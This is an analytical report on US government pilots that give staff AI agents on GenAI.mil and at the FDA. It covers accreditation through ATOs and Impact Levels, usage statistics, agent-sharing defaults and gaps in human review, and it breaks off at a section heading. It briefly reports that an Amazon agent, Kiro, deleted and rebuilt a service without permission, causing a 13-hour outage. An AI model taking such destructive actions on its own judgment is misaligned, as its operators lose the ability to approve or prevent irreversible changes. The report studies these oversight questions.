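# Government pilots of AI agents with wide staff access: oversight, accreditation and the risks of autonomous tool use

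## What an AI agent is and how governments approve computer systems

An AI agent is a computer system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a file search, an email account or a database, and each request the agent makes to one is known as a tool call. Since late 2025, government bodies have begun giving large numbers of staff access to agents. Personnel on GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, built over 100,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made agents available to all its employees.

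### One office task, step by step

Suppose an analyst has to compile a quarterly inspection report from three folders, one each for the north, south and west offices, and email it to the deputy director. If she uses a chatbot, the chatbot only writes the draft. She opens the folders herself, pastes the figures into the chat window, corrects the draft it returns and sends the report from her own account.

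With an agent, she types the whole job as one instruction. The model first writes a plan to read the folders, merge the figures, write the report and send it. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, which in this case requests a list of the files in the north folder. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, runs the request under an account with a particular set of permissions and returns the list as text. The model uses that result to produce the next step, and the cycle repeats until its output states that the job is complete.

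Now suppose the south folder is empty because the office saved its file somewhere else. The model searches more widely and uses last year's spreadsheet, so one column of the report is out of date. Nobody had told it whether to do this, and coping with such gaps is a large part of why people want agents. The staff directory then returns two people with the deputy director's surname, and the model picks the first and sends the email through a tool call.

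Until the agent calls the send command, the worst result is a bad draft, which a chatbot could also have produced. Sending the draft turns the mistake into an action. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, makes a similar distinction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding that equips the model with tools for "discretionary actions". The request covers systems whose actions "affect external state", meaning they make persistent changes outside the agent system. It excludes chatbots, as well as document-lookup systems that are not set up to act autonomously.

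The line between answering and acting is a little fuzzy in practice. Saving the draft to a shared folder also changes something outside the agent, but the analyst can delete the file, whereas an email to the wrong person can't be unsent. An agent can also take a wrong action when its answer is right, such as emailing an accurate report to a stranger.

Early errors also carry forward. The stale spreadsheet came in halfway through the task, and every later step relied on it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its US, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, warns that one component can pass a fabricated output to the next, and that a single error in a tightly connected system can cause failures throughout.

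Breaking Defense recounts a case first reported by the *Financial Times*, in which an Amazon Web Services agent called Kiro purportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. The agent could do this without asking anyone's permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. A chatbot could only have suggested the deletion. The account is second-hand and doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but it does show how important it can be to require an agent to ask permission before acting.

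Breaking Defense reports that some of the most popular agents on GenAI.mil draft standard staff documents, which a human user is supposed to review before submitting. This review gives the user control over what is submitted only if they actually read the draft.

### Three things that go by the name of agent

The programmer Simon Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that "agent" has many definitions and that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares theirs. Government announcements have the same problem, since they use the word for at least three quite different products.

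One kind of system called an agent is an assistant restricted to a few documents. First Lieutenant Anthony Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a July 2026 session at an Air Force base in Oklahoma where facilitators demonstrated how to build an agent on a single authoritative source, such as the service's dress and appearance instruction. An airman can ask it about a uniform and get an answer drawn from that document. If the answer is wrong, the airman may wear the wrong uniform. By NIST's test, this assistant is hardly an agent, because it changes nothing outside itself.

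Another is a fixed multi-step workflow. The AI company Anthropic separates workflows, in which code written in advance sets the order of the steps, from agents proper, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* gives examples of the former: running a new employee's onboarding checklist across email and calendar, or drafting a report that a user must sign off before publication. A workflow can certainly act. But somebody laid down the sequence beforehand, so somebody can test it beforehand. (Google's description allows for workflows with some unpredictable logic inside them, so the boundary is not perfectly clean.)

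Another kind of system chooses its own tool calls, like the analyst's report compiler. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes such systems as adapting to feedback and intermediate results. This makes them appealing, but it also means no one can list in advance everything they will do.

These systems would handle the empty south folder differently. A document-bound assistant would not be searching folders or sending email at all. A workflow would stop with an error or send a report with a blank column. It would do the same thing every time, so a tester who tried an empty folder would find the fault within an afternoon. A self-directing system would improvise, and its response might be sensible one day and bad the next.

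The risk depends on whether the announced system is a rigid workflow or a self-directing agent, and on which tools it can use. A rigid workflow that can delete records could do far more damage than a self-directing agent that can only read them.

Official statements often leave unclear how far an agent directs itself. The FDA defines agentic AI as systems that achieve specific goals by "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions", which suggests agents that largely direct themselves. But the same announcement says the tools will let staff create "more complex AI workflows", which may mean something much more limited. The Pentagon's count of 100,000 agents is unclear in the same way. Staff made them with a version of Google's Agent Designer, software that turns a description in ordinary language into a working agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* documentation covers single-step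 and multi-step agents, recurring scheduled runs, and links to Gmail, Google Drive and the task tracker Jira, but it describes the commercial product, and the military version may offer less. Most of the 100,000 agents may only do simple tasks such as looking up uniform rules, but the count alone doesn't show whether that is so.

### The official who signs, and the grading of information

A named official must authorize any information system before a US agency uses it for real work. NIST's glossary entry *security authorization to operate* defines this authorization to operate (ATO) as a management decision by one or more senior federal officials to authorize a system's operation and "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, other organizations, individuals and the nation. The decision is based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. An ATO is therefore a judgement that the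 remaining risk is tolerable, and it does not certify that the system gives right answers.

How much risk is tolerable depends on what information the system will hold. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a large category between public information and classified secrets. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the military's computing. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines CUI as information that federal agencies produce or hold and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows them to protect with special handling. Medical records and export-controlled technical drawings are typical examples. Much of this information could hurt someone if it got out.

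Most current AI tools run in the cloud, on a supplier's computers, so the government vets the supplier's service too. For civilian agencies, this happens through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses each cloud service once, to a common standard, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's own ATO. The old grades of Low, Moderate and High have become classes B, C and D, and a new class A covers suppliers working toward a higher class. Existing certifications don't come fully under the new rules until January 2027, so both sets of names are in use for now.

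Some cloud services are open only to government agencies, or to agencies and their contractors. DISA uses the term "federal government community cloud" for one that military and civilian agencies share. The FDA says it built its agent tools in "a high-security GovCloud environment". GovCloud is a common label for a section of a commercial cloud reserved for government work. The label indicates where the data is stored and who else uses the cloud, but not what an agent may do with the data.

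The US military adds its own scale, the Impact Levels, to FedRAMP. The levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the information and by the harm that would follow if outsiders saw it, someone corrupted it or users lost access to it. The scale skips numbers because DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. DISA defines the remaining four as follows.

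| Impact Level | Information the service may hold | Who may share the service | Where the security assessment starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and some non-public information less sensitive than CUI | Anyone, including businesses and the public | FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | CUI and other military mission data | Mainly federal, state, local and tribal government, and firms supporting them | FedRAMP Moderate plus military requirements |
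| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | The military alone, or the federal government and its contractors | FedRAMP High plus military requirements |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | As for Level 5, on dedicated infrastructure separate from the supplier's other services | FedRAMP High plus requirements for classified systems |

These definitions come from the January 2025 edition of the guide. DISA issued a newer edition on 30 June 2026. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by the security contractor InfusionPoints, the main changes concern suppliers' personnel and facilities, and Levels 4, 5 and 6 remain.

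For commercial cloud services at Levels 4 to 6, approval takes two steps. DISA first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization if it finds the service secure enough to host military information at a given level. Then an official in the part of the military that wants to use the service weighs the risk to that organization's information and accepts it by issuing an ATO. The agents on GenAI.mil have an ATO at Level 5. Breaking Defense describes this as permission for unclassified tasks, which is accurate but understates how sensitive the material can be, because Level 5 exists for the more sensitive kinds of CUI and for unclassified national security systems.

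Some press reports also mention a "Level 7". The term became widely known in May 2026, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* uses "Impact Level 7" without defining it, and reporters have described it differently. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says it supports "highly restricted data". The German broadcaster DW wrote that Levels 6 and 7 both go up to secret, which can hardly be right, since Level 6 already does and a seventh level would add nothing. DISA's 2025 guide has no Level 7. It stops at secret and leaves anything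 higher to separate policies. "Level 7" is probably shorthand for networks above secret, with no published definition.

### Opening the tools to everyone

A specialist trial of new software usually has a small technical team, one task and a known set of data. The team can list the system's intended uses, and testers can check the system against that list. Wide staff access removes most of these conditions. According to Highland, more than 3 million military and civilian personnel have access to GenAI.mil's first tool. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told Federal News Network that the department wants its models available to "anybody with a [Common Access Card]" (the standard military identity card), including contractors.

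There is a decent argument for letting staff build their own agents. The people who fill in travel vouchers and award packages know which tasks are tedious, and no central office would have thought of every use. The FDA ran a two-month challenge in which staff built their own agents and demonstrated them to colleagues. Robert Malpass, another Pentagon AI official quoted by Breaking Defense, likes that people can fit the tools to their own context. Mapes adds that the military cannot take five or ten years to adopt each new technology.

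The drawback is that nobody listed the uses in advance, so nobody tested for them. Few of the builders are technical. A programmer writing the analyst's report compiler would probably check what happens when two people share a surname. The analyst has no particular reason to, since the agent builder is meant to spare her from thinking like a programmer. Colleagues may not catch the problem either. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million sessions (each being one use of one agent by one user) by mid-April, or about eleven per agent. Since a popular agent may draw thousands of sessions a week, many of the others have probably had only a handful, and perhaps no user besides their maker.

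How worrying this is depends on what the agents can do. If nearly all of them only answer questions from documents, the risk of having many amateur builders is mainly wrong answers on matters such as uniforms. If a fair share of them can send, change or delete things, the lack of a list of uses matters much more.

The five countries' agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate guidance. In a specialist trial, one manager can follow that advice by picking a suitable task, but when all staff can build agents, each of them has to decide afresh whether a task is low-risk. GenAI.mil, where staff make that decision, is approved to hold controlled unclassified information (CUI).

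## Which agencies gave agents to their staff, and on what terms

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 as a chatbot. Three months later, when more than a million people had used the site, staff became able to build agents on it. The FDA had introduced its agent tool on 1 December 2025, slightly before GenAI.mil opened, and made its use optional for employees.

### From chatbot to agent platform

Few people in the US military had used generative AI at work before GenAI.mil. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, put the number at roughly 80,000. He told a September conference that they had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

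The Pentagon's new AI platform offered one product, Gemini for Government, to anyone with a Common Access Card and a connection to the department's unclassified network, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). A green banner listed what users could and couldn't share, and the tool displayed reminders to double-check everything. Some employees received a pop-up invitation to the platform, which a few suspected was a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reassured them.

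The Pentagon's AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced the launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The announcement describes two ways the chatbot drew on information beyond its training. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model before it answers, and it was linked to Google Search. CDAO says the search link "dramatically" reduced made-up answers, but gives no error rate before or after.

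Google Cloud (2025) also promised never to use the department's data to train its public models. This addresses the worry that military information might surface in a product anyone can buy. It does not restrict who inside the department can see what, which becomes the bigger concern once staff share agents.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the whole department. Its seven "pace setting projects" include GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents (CDAO, 2026), so agents were official policy two months before most staff could build any. The memo's orders on approvals and model updates also affect how officials authorize agents. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile opinion essay, quotes the memo's aim of an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

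The military services adopted GenAI.mil quickly. By early February, five of the six branches had named it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

Agent Designer launched on 10 March. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* told all 3 million personnel that they could use it to build "custom AI assistants" without coding experience. According to the notice, the assistants could carry out multi-step tasks, take in "various data sources" and be shared with teams "for immediate deployment". Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, citing Bloomberg, also reported eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarizing meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defense strategy.

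In *Gemini for Government*, Google vice president Kelly (2026) suggested using the tool to draft award submissions and break a large goal into a checklist. The Pentagon went further, suggesting that analysts could turn images containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos and that comptrollers could build apps to analyze financial data. Level 5 approval permits such work.

In June, CDAO moved more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the platform from an older search engine, GAMECHANGER. CDAO retired GAMECHANGER on 26 June, the same day users got a trial version of the new search, and expected the full version later that summer.

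ChatGPT and Grok took longer to reach staff. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the platform in February (Breaking Defense, *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, 2026), but staff could not use either model until 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both have Level 5 clearance. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for any purpose its leaders deemed lawful. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in late August a federal judge called the designation and the actions that followed "illegal and baseless".

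The August additions also gave staff more ways to make their own assistants. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the Pentagon's release, which says that ChatGPT Mil centers on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A custom GPT is a copy of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions and files for a recurring job, similar to the simpler agents in Agent Designer. Grok for Government comes with "reusable playbooks". Anyone compiling a complete list of what staff have built would now have to check several companies' products.

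Mazol said at a conference in September that the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks, and into special access programs, which restrict information even more tightly. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. He was worried about computing capacity. An agent runs the model at every step of a task, so it can easily use several times as much computing power as a chatbot uses for an answer.

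On 13 November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports. The change follows a White House order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and doesn't reflect a new kind of technology. Existing programs continue, and the department plans to add more models to GenAI.mil, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

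### Building an agent and passing it on

*Why This Matters*, an unofficial user guide, shows how little a GenAI.mil user had to do to make an agent in March 2026. Its example is an assistant that helps staff build forms and small apps with Microsoft's office software. The user opens Agent Designer, clicks a card for the main agent and enters a name, a description of up to 128 characters and a block of instructions, then picks a model and saves. The guide estimates that this takes three minutes, which is believable because it supplies all the text to paste.

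Nearly all the effort goes into the instructions, which are written in plain English. The guide's version tells the agent to ask for missing details before it writes any code, and to say when it isn't sure that a function exists. The guide includes these rules because Gemini, without them, invented functions and wrote code in the wrong language. The rules probably help, but nothing in the instructions box forces the model to follow them.

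Users can also click a plus sign to add more agents under the first. The guide recommends a coordinator that passes each question to one of four specialist agents, on the grounds that an agent with a narrow subject gives more consistent answers.

The finished assistant produces only text. If the user wants a new list in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for shared files and records, the assistant writes the rows, and the user pastes them into Notepad, saves the file and uploads it to SharePoint. By the NIST test, this is a document-writing assistant, regardless of its label in the menu.

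This arrangement is safer than letting an agent edit SharePoint directly, but perhaps not by as much as it seems, because some of the text the agent writes is code for apps that update or delete records, or for automated flows that send email. Suppose a supply clerk asks for a button that removes closed requests, and the agent writes a formula that removes open ones too. If the clerk pastes it in and presses the button, the open requests are deleted even though a person took every action. Someone who needs an agent to write the formula is unlikely to spot the mistake by reading it.

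The public record establishes several kinds of material that GenAI.mil can draw on:

- files that users upload, which came to more than 6.9 million documents by the count in CDO Magazine (2026)
- the public web, through Google Search
- images, including those that contain CUI
- the defense policy library that came over from GAMECHANGER

It is much less clear whether GenAI.mil agents have connectors, the links that let an agent use a live data store or application. Google Cloud says its goal is for staff to build agents that "connect securely to existing systems and enterprise applications". Its commercial manuals describe such links, but the military version may not have them switched on. The Pentagon's launch notice mentions "various data sources" without naming any, and the SharePoint routine in the unofficial guide suggests that at least some users had no live link to Microsoft's software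 in the first weeks. It is therefore still unclear whether a typical GenAI.mil agent can send an email.

In the commercial product, an agent's owner shares it from a gallery by selecting "Share" and entering colleagues' addresses or copying a link, according to Google Cloud's *Share an agent*. By default, the owner can share with any individual in the organization without an administrator's approval, but sharing with groups is off. If an administrator turns on review, someone must check the recipients and approve each request before the agent is shared.

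When an owner shares an agent, colleagues can question it about every data source the owner attached, including files they have no permission to open. For example, a supervisor might attach a folder of performance reviews to an agent that drafts award nominations, then share the agent with the whole office because it works well. Any colleague could then ask it about a coworker's reviews, which the supervisor never meant to share.

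These are Google's general defaults, and the Pentagon may well have tightened them. The phrase "immediate deployment" in the launch notice is only weak evidence that the system has no review step, because it is marketing language and may not reflect the administrator's settings.

### What the counts measure

Officials most often quote a figure of 1.7 million users, out of about 3 million people who could use GenAI.mil. The figure counts everyone who has used it at least once since launch, including anyone who tried it once in December and never came back.

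Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a page sponsored by Google, misreports this as "1.7 million daily users". The confusion may have started with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Three months later, Mazol estimated that about half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day. That is less than a third of those who have tried it and about one in six of the workforce, but still a lot of people for a tool less than a year old.

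The total rose fastest at the start. Google's head of public sector business gave the early figures in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) extends the count to July.

| Date | People who had used GenAI.mil | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week after launch | 500,000 | Nextgov |
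| One month after launch | 1 million | Nextgov |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Breaking Defense |
| Late April | More than 1.3 million | Nextgov |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | Over 1.6 million | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Harper |

The reported total may have stayed at 1.7 million from July to September because most people with desk jobs had already tried the platform, or because Mazol repeated July's number. The second explanation is more likely given a report from the same week in September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that figure to a top Pentagon official, and the number of people who used the site in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Either the 1.7 million was out of date, perhaps because ChatGPT had just drawn in new users, or the 2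 million counted something other than individual people. For now, the lower figure is better supported.

Counts of agents need even more care. The official who gave Breaking Defense the figures of 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions by mid-April also said that staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week, which is fewer than two per agent. Even if each session belonged to a different person, no more than about 15% of the platform's roughly 1.2 million users used an agent in a given week, and the real share must have been lower.

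Weekly use may also have fallen as the novelty wore off. The 1.1 million sessions in about five weeks average about 220,000 a week, well above the 180,000 the official gave as the current rate. But the figures are round and the dates approximate, so the drop may not be real.

CDO Magazine's May article gives a lower total of 870,000 agent sessions. A running total can't fall, so the LinkedIn post behind the article may have been old or based on a different way of counting sessions. The same post reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 prompts each since December. One session can contain many prompts, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GenAI.mil was mainly a chatbot with some agents attached in the spring of 2026.

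By late June, CDAO was speaking of "hundreds of thousands" of agents. It didn't say how many were still in use, and a count of agents built will include tests, duplicates and one-off exercises from training classes.

### The FDA's terms

The FDA decides whether drugs, vaccines and medical devices may be sold, so its staff handle companies' unpublished trial results and trade secrets. The agency had already given employees a chatbot-style assistant called Elsa in May 2025. More than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to internal data cited by the FDA.

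The FDA added agents to this, and BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier* dates the announcement to 1 December 2025. The FDA's intended uses include meeting management and administrative work, but also pre-market reviews, inspections and the monitoring of products already on sale. The agency says that use is "entirely optional" and that the models don't train on what staff type in or on anything that regulated companies submit. It doesn't say in the release which tools the agents can call or whether they can change records.

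Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* quotes an email to the health news outlet STAT in which a spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said that the agents make no regulatory decisions. He wrote that staff review and validate all AI outputs before using them in any official regulatory action.

The FDA's promise sets a clearer limit than the Pentagon has set for GenAI.mil, but an agent can influence a decision without making it. A reviewer might ask for a summary of several hundred side-effect reports, and the agent might leave out a cluster of liver injuries. If she checked that the summary was coherent and then made the decision herself, the FDA would have kept its promise, but the omission would still have affected the outcome. She would have had to go back to the reports to catch it, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her.

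The FDA also lists "review validation" as a task for agents, but it is unclear from the release whether an agent would check a human reviewer's work or material drafted by another agent. Checking a human's work could add a useful second look. If an agent is checking another agent's draft, the spokesperson's assurance depends on how much the human between them actually does.

For comparison, BioSpace reports that the drug company Daiichi Sankyo spent six weeks writing the code for an agent system to help answer questions from patients and doctors, and nine months discussing it with the company's lawyers. A system that answers the public justifies more caution than an internal tool, though mistakes by an internal tool that helps review new drugs could also be serious.

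### Free to decline, or expected to join in

In the GenAI.mil launch email that Lopez quoted, Hegseth said he expected the whole workforce to start using the platform immediately, and he wanted AI in their routine "every single day". Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, treated the accompanying memo as an instruction. Pentagon News repeated Hegseth's expectation when ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later.

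Other officials describe the growth differently. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that it had been "organic" and that the department doesn't prescribe how employees use the tools. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He also said that staff were "pressurized to use it", although he had just been talking about the war with Iran and may have meant pressure of work.

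These accounts are more consistent than they first appear, because leaders pressed staff to use the platform but left them to work out what to use it for. This is a good way to discover uses that nobody at headquarters would have thought of. But staff who would rather not use an agent for a certain task may feel obliged to find some task for one, and no one with a view of the whole system has chosen which tasks are safe.

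Staff cuts add to the pressure. Glassman acknowledged that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program. He described a short-handed team that had to produce a report for Congress. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could, and a week later they told him it was their best report in five years. It may have been, but that is the team's own judgment, and a team without enough people to write a report also lacks the people to check it.

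Training has lagged behind use. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training, with others still on a waiting list, when 1.5 million had used the platform. That is about one in thirty, though others may have taken the free online course. He was relaxed about the risk, arguing that staff can also misuse a web browser and that the department has policies against misuse. That comparison suits a chatbot, where the main danger is a person typing in something they shouldn't, better than an agent, which can email the wrong person even when its user follows every rule.

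Because use is voluntary at the FDA, a reviewer who distrusts an agent can go back to doing the job by hand without having to explain why. Voluntary uptake is also better evidence that a tool is useful. When a secretary of defense tells everyone to log in, the number who do mostly measures obedience, so Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is more informative than the 1.7 million who logged in.

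### How much time the agents save

The most specific claims come from the GenAI.mil Task Force, a specialist team that CDAO set up to speed adoption. Collins (2026) says in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that the team has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. MeriTalk reported that the team's lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, described two results at a conference on 6 November.

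In one case, his team worked with soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, to build an agent that cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. In the other, the team worked with the FBI, the Coast Guard and military personnel to build an agent for the White House's World Cup task force. It cut the time to write a spot report, a short account of an event as it happens, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

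These would be large gains, but MeriTalk describes no study design. It doesn't report how many times anyone timed the work, whether the same people did it both ways, or whether the faster version was as accurate. It is also unclear whether the 90 seconds include the time an officer spends reading the report before sending it. If they don't, and a careful read takes four minutes, the saving is still impressive but considerably smaller.

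Nor do the results say much about the agents that ordinary staff make. Hetrick's team consists of people who know the technology, sitting next to people who know the job, and it builds with two other military data systems as well as GenAI.mil. A logistics clerk alone with Agent Designer has neither the expert help nor, probably, the extra data. (Army Cyber Command has a specialist effort of its own, in which people still check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).)

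Some useful tools for staff don't need agents. The Army built Staff Sgt. Star, a chat-only tool, in under three months. It answers recruiters' questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs, from a set of approved documents. An Army specialist told MeriTalk that it reduces demands on senior recruiters and can cut unnecessary help-desk requests, but gave no figures.

Other savings claims are less rigorous. Michael described congressional reports that would take 200 hours of staff time and now take five, but he was imagining what a typical user might say. Nextgov relayed examples from the department, including a laboratory director who drafted statements of work in hours instead of weeks. Another user, at Navy Recruiting Command, built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, which saves an estimated ten weeks of labor a year. These examples concern generative AI in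 general, and Nextgov doesn't say that either person used an agent. The department also chose the examples itself, so they probably leave out cases where the tools wasted staff time.

Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors. He has a point about the department as a whole, where gains are hard to separate from the effects of staff cuts and a war, but the time saved on a spot report can be measured. The task force could take forty incidents, have officers write up half with the agent and half without, time each report until it is sent, and ask someone who doesn't know which reports used the agent to mark the errors. The test would take a few days and would show whether the agent saves time once officers have checked its work.

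## What an authorization to operate covers when staff build their own agents

Pentagon staff built nearly 3,000 agents a day on GenAI.mil in the first five weeks, all under an authorization to operate (ATO) at Impact Level 5. No official could have read the instructions for so many agents, let alone tested them. The ATO almost certainly covers the platform and leaves the checking of each agent to the person who made it.

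### Seven steps to a signature

Federal agencies normally reach an ATO through the Risk Management Framework, a process that NIST publishes for information systems of any kind. For an agency that wants to give its staff an agent builder, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare. The agency names the people responsible and draws the authorization boundary, a line around everything the official will be signing for.
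2. Categorize. It grades the harm that would follow if the information leaked, if someone altered it or if staff lost access to it. Personnel files score higher than press releases.
3. Select. It picks security controls, such as login rules and activity logs, from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and write down how each one works.
5. Assess. An assessor checks whether the controls exist and do their job.
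6. Authorize. A senior official reads the results and either accepts the remaining risk or refuses.
7. Monitor. The agency watches for new weaknesses and for changes to the system, and tells the official, who can withdraw the approval.

The person who signs the authorization, whom NIST calls the "authorizing official", rarely tests anything themselves. They work from a package containing the security plan (a description of the system and its controls), the assessor's report, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

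The official who signs therefore accepts the risk of the system as the plan describes it, for example as a set of assistants that answer questions from uploaded files.

An assessor can check that an agent builder requires a login, keeps logs and encrypts files, but can't check what the agents do, because staff haven't built them yet. The assessor could build a few dozen sample agents and try to make them do things they shouldn't. That would be worth doing, though the samples won't include most of the agents a million users build.

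### What the Level 5 approval covers

ATO packages are rarely public, so the best evidence is what officials and suppliers have said. The official who gave Breaking Defense the agent counts said the authorization shows "that it meets rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". The official also said that a framework with "clear operational boundaries" maintains the authorization, but didn't describe them. The Department of War claims that all tools on GenAI.mil are certified for CUI and Level 5, which seems to refer to products such as Gemini. Lopez also describes Gemini as cleared for Level 5.

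In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes that GenAI.mil can ease delays by "enabling platform-level ATO rather than model-level ATO". On this reading, one authorization to operate (ATO) covers the platform, and new models can be added under it. Courtney is describing what a shared platform makes possible and doesn't claim to have seen the ATO's terms. He also reports that ATOs in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer, which makes a separate one for each agent impractical.

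A new agent might still get some lighter check, though the Department of War mentioned none in its launch notice. The most likely review is whatever the agent's maker does, plus any administrator approval the Pentagon requires before the agent is shared.

Some AI applications get their own approval. The Air Force, for example, awarded a Level 5 ATO to eJARVIS, an application that analyzes energy and utility data for its bases. An office that built something similar in Agent Designer would apparently need no ATO beyond the platform's. That is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, just as nobody authorizes each spreadsheet, but much less reasonable for one that can take actions.

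Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists the product's approval status feature by feature, with connectors treated separately. The table compares the September 2026 edition of the guidance with the one Google Cloud reviewed in July.

| Feature | FedRAMP High, September | Level 4, July | Level 4, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading documents | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized |
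| Agent Designer | Authorized | Submitted | DISA review |
| Gallery of shared agents | Authorized | Submitted | DISA review |
| Live connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar | Authorized | Not listed | DISA review |
| Live connectors to other companies' software, such as Microsoft Office 365 | Authorized | Not listed | DISA review |
| Model Armor, a filter for hostile prompts | Authorized | With an outside assessor | DISA review |

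Google lists the live connectors as pending at Level 5, which makes it less likely that an ordinary GenAI.mil agent could search a live mailbox in September, let alone send from one. Some connectors that first copy data into Google's own storage can already meet the Level 5 requirements.

The Pentagon opened Agent Designer to 3 million people in March and says the agents have a Level 5 ATO, yet six months later Google's guidance still listed the tool as under review at Level 4, the less demanding grade. The mismatch shows that approving a product doesn't automatically approve every feature in it. It doesn't show that GenAI.mil's agents lack approval, because Google writes this guidance for government customers in general. GenAI.mil may run on a version that DISA assessed separately, or a Pentagon official may have accepted the risk before DISA finished its review.

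Google also lists unauthorized features that customers can't switch off. It recommends a risk assessment before anyone grants an authorization, and tells customers to train their personnel not to use those features. Training could be enough in an office of thirty people, but in a workforce of 3 million, somebody will use them.

Complying with the authorization rules can mean turning off a safeguard. DISA hasn't finished reviewing Model Armor, one of Google's defenses against hostile text, so Google gives Level 4 customers instructions for disabling it.

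### Adding email to an agent that reads documents

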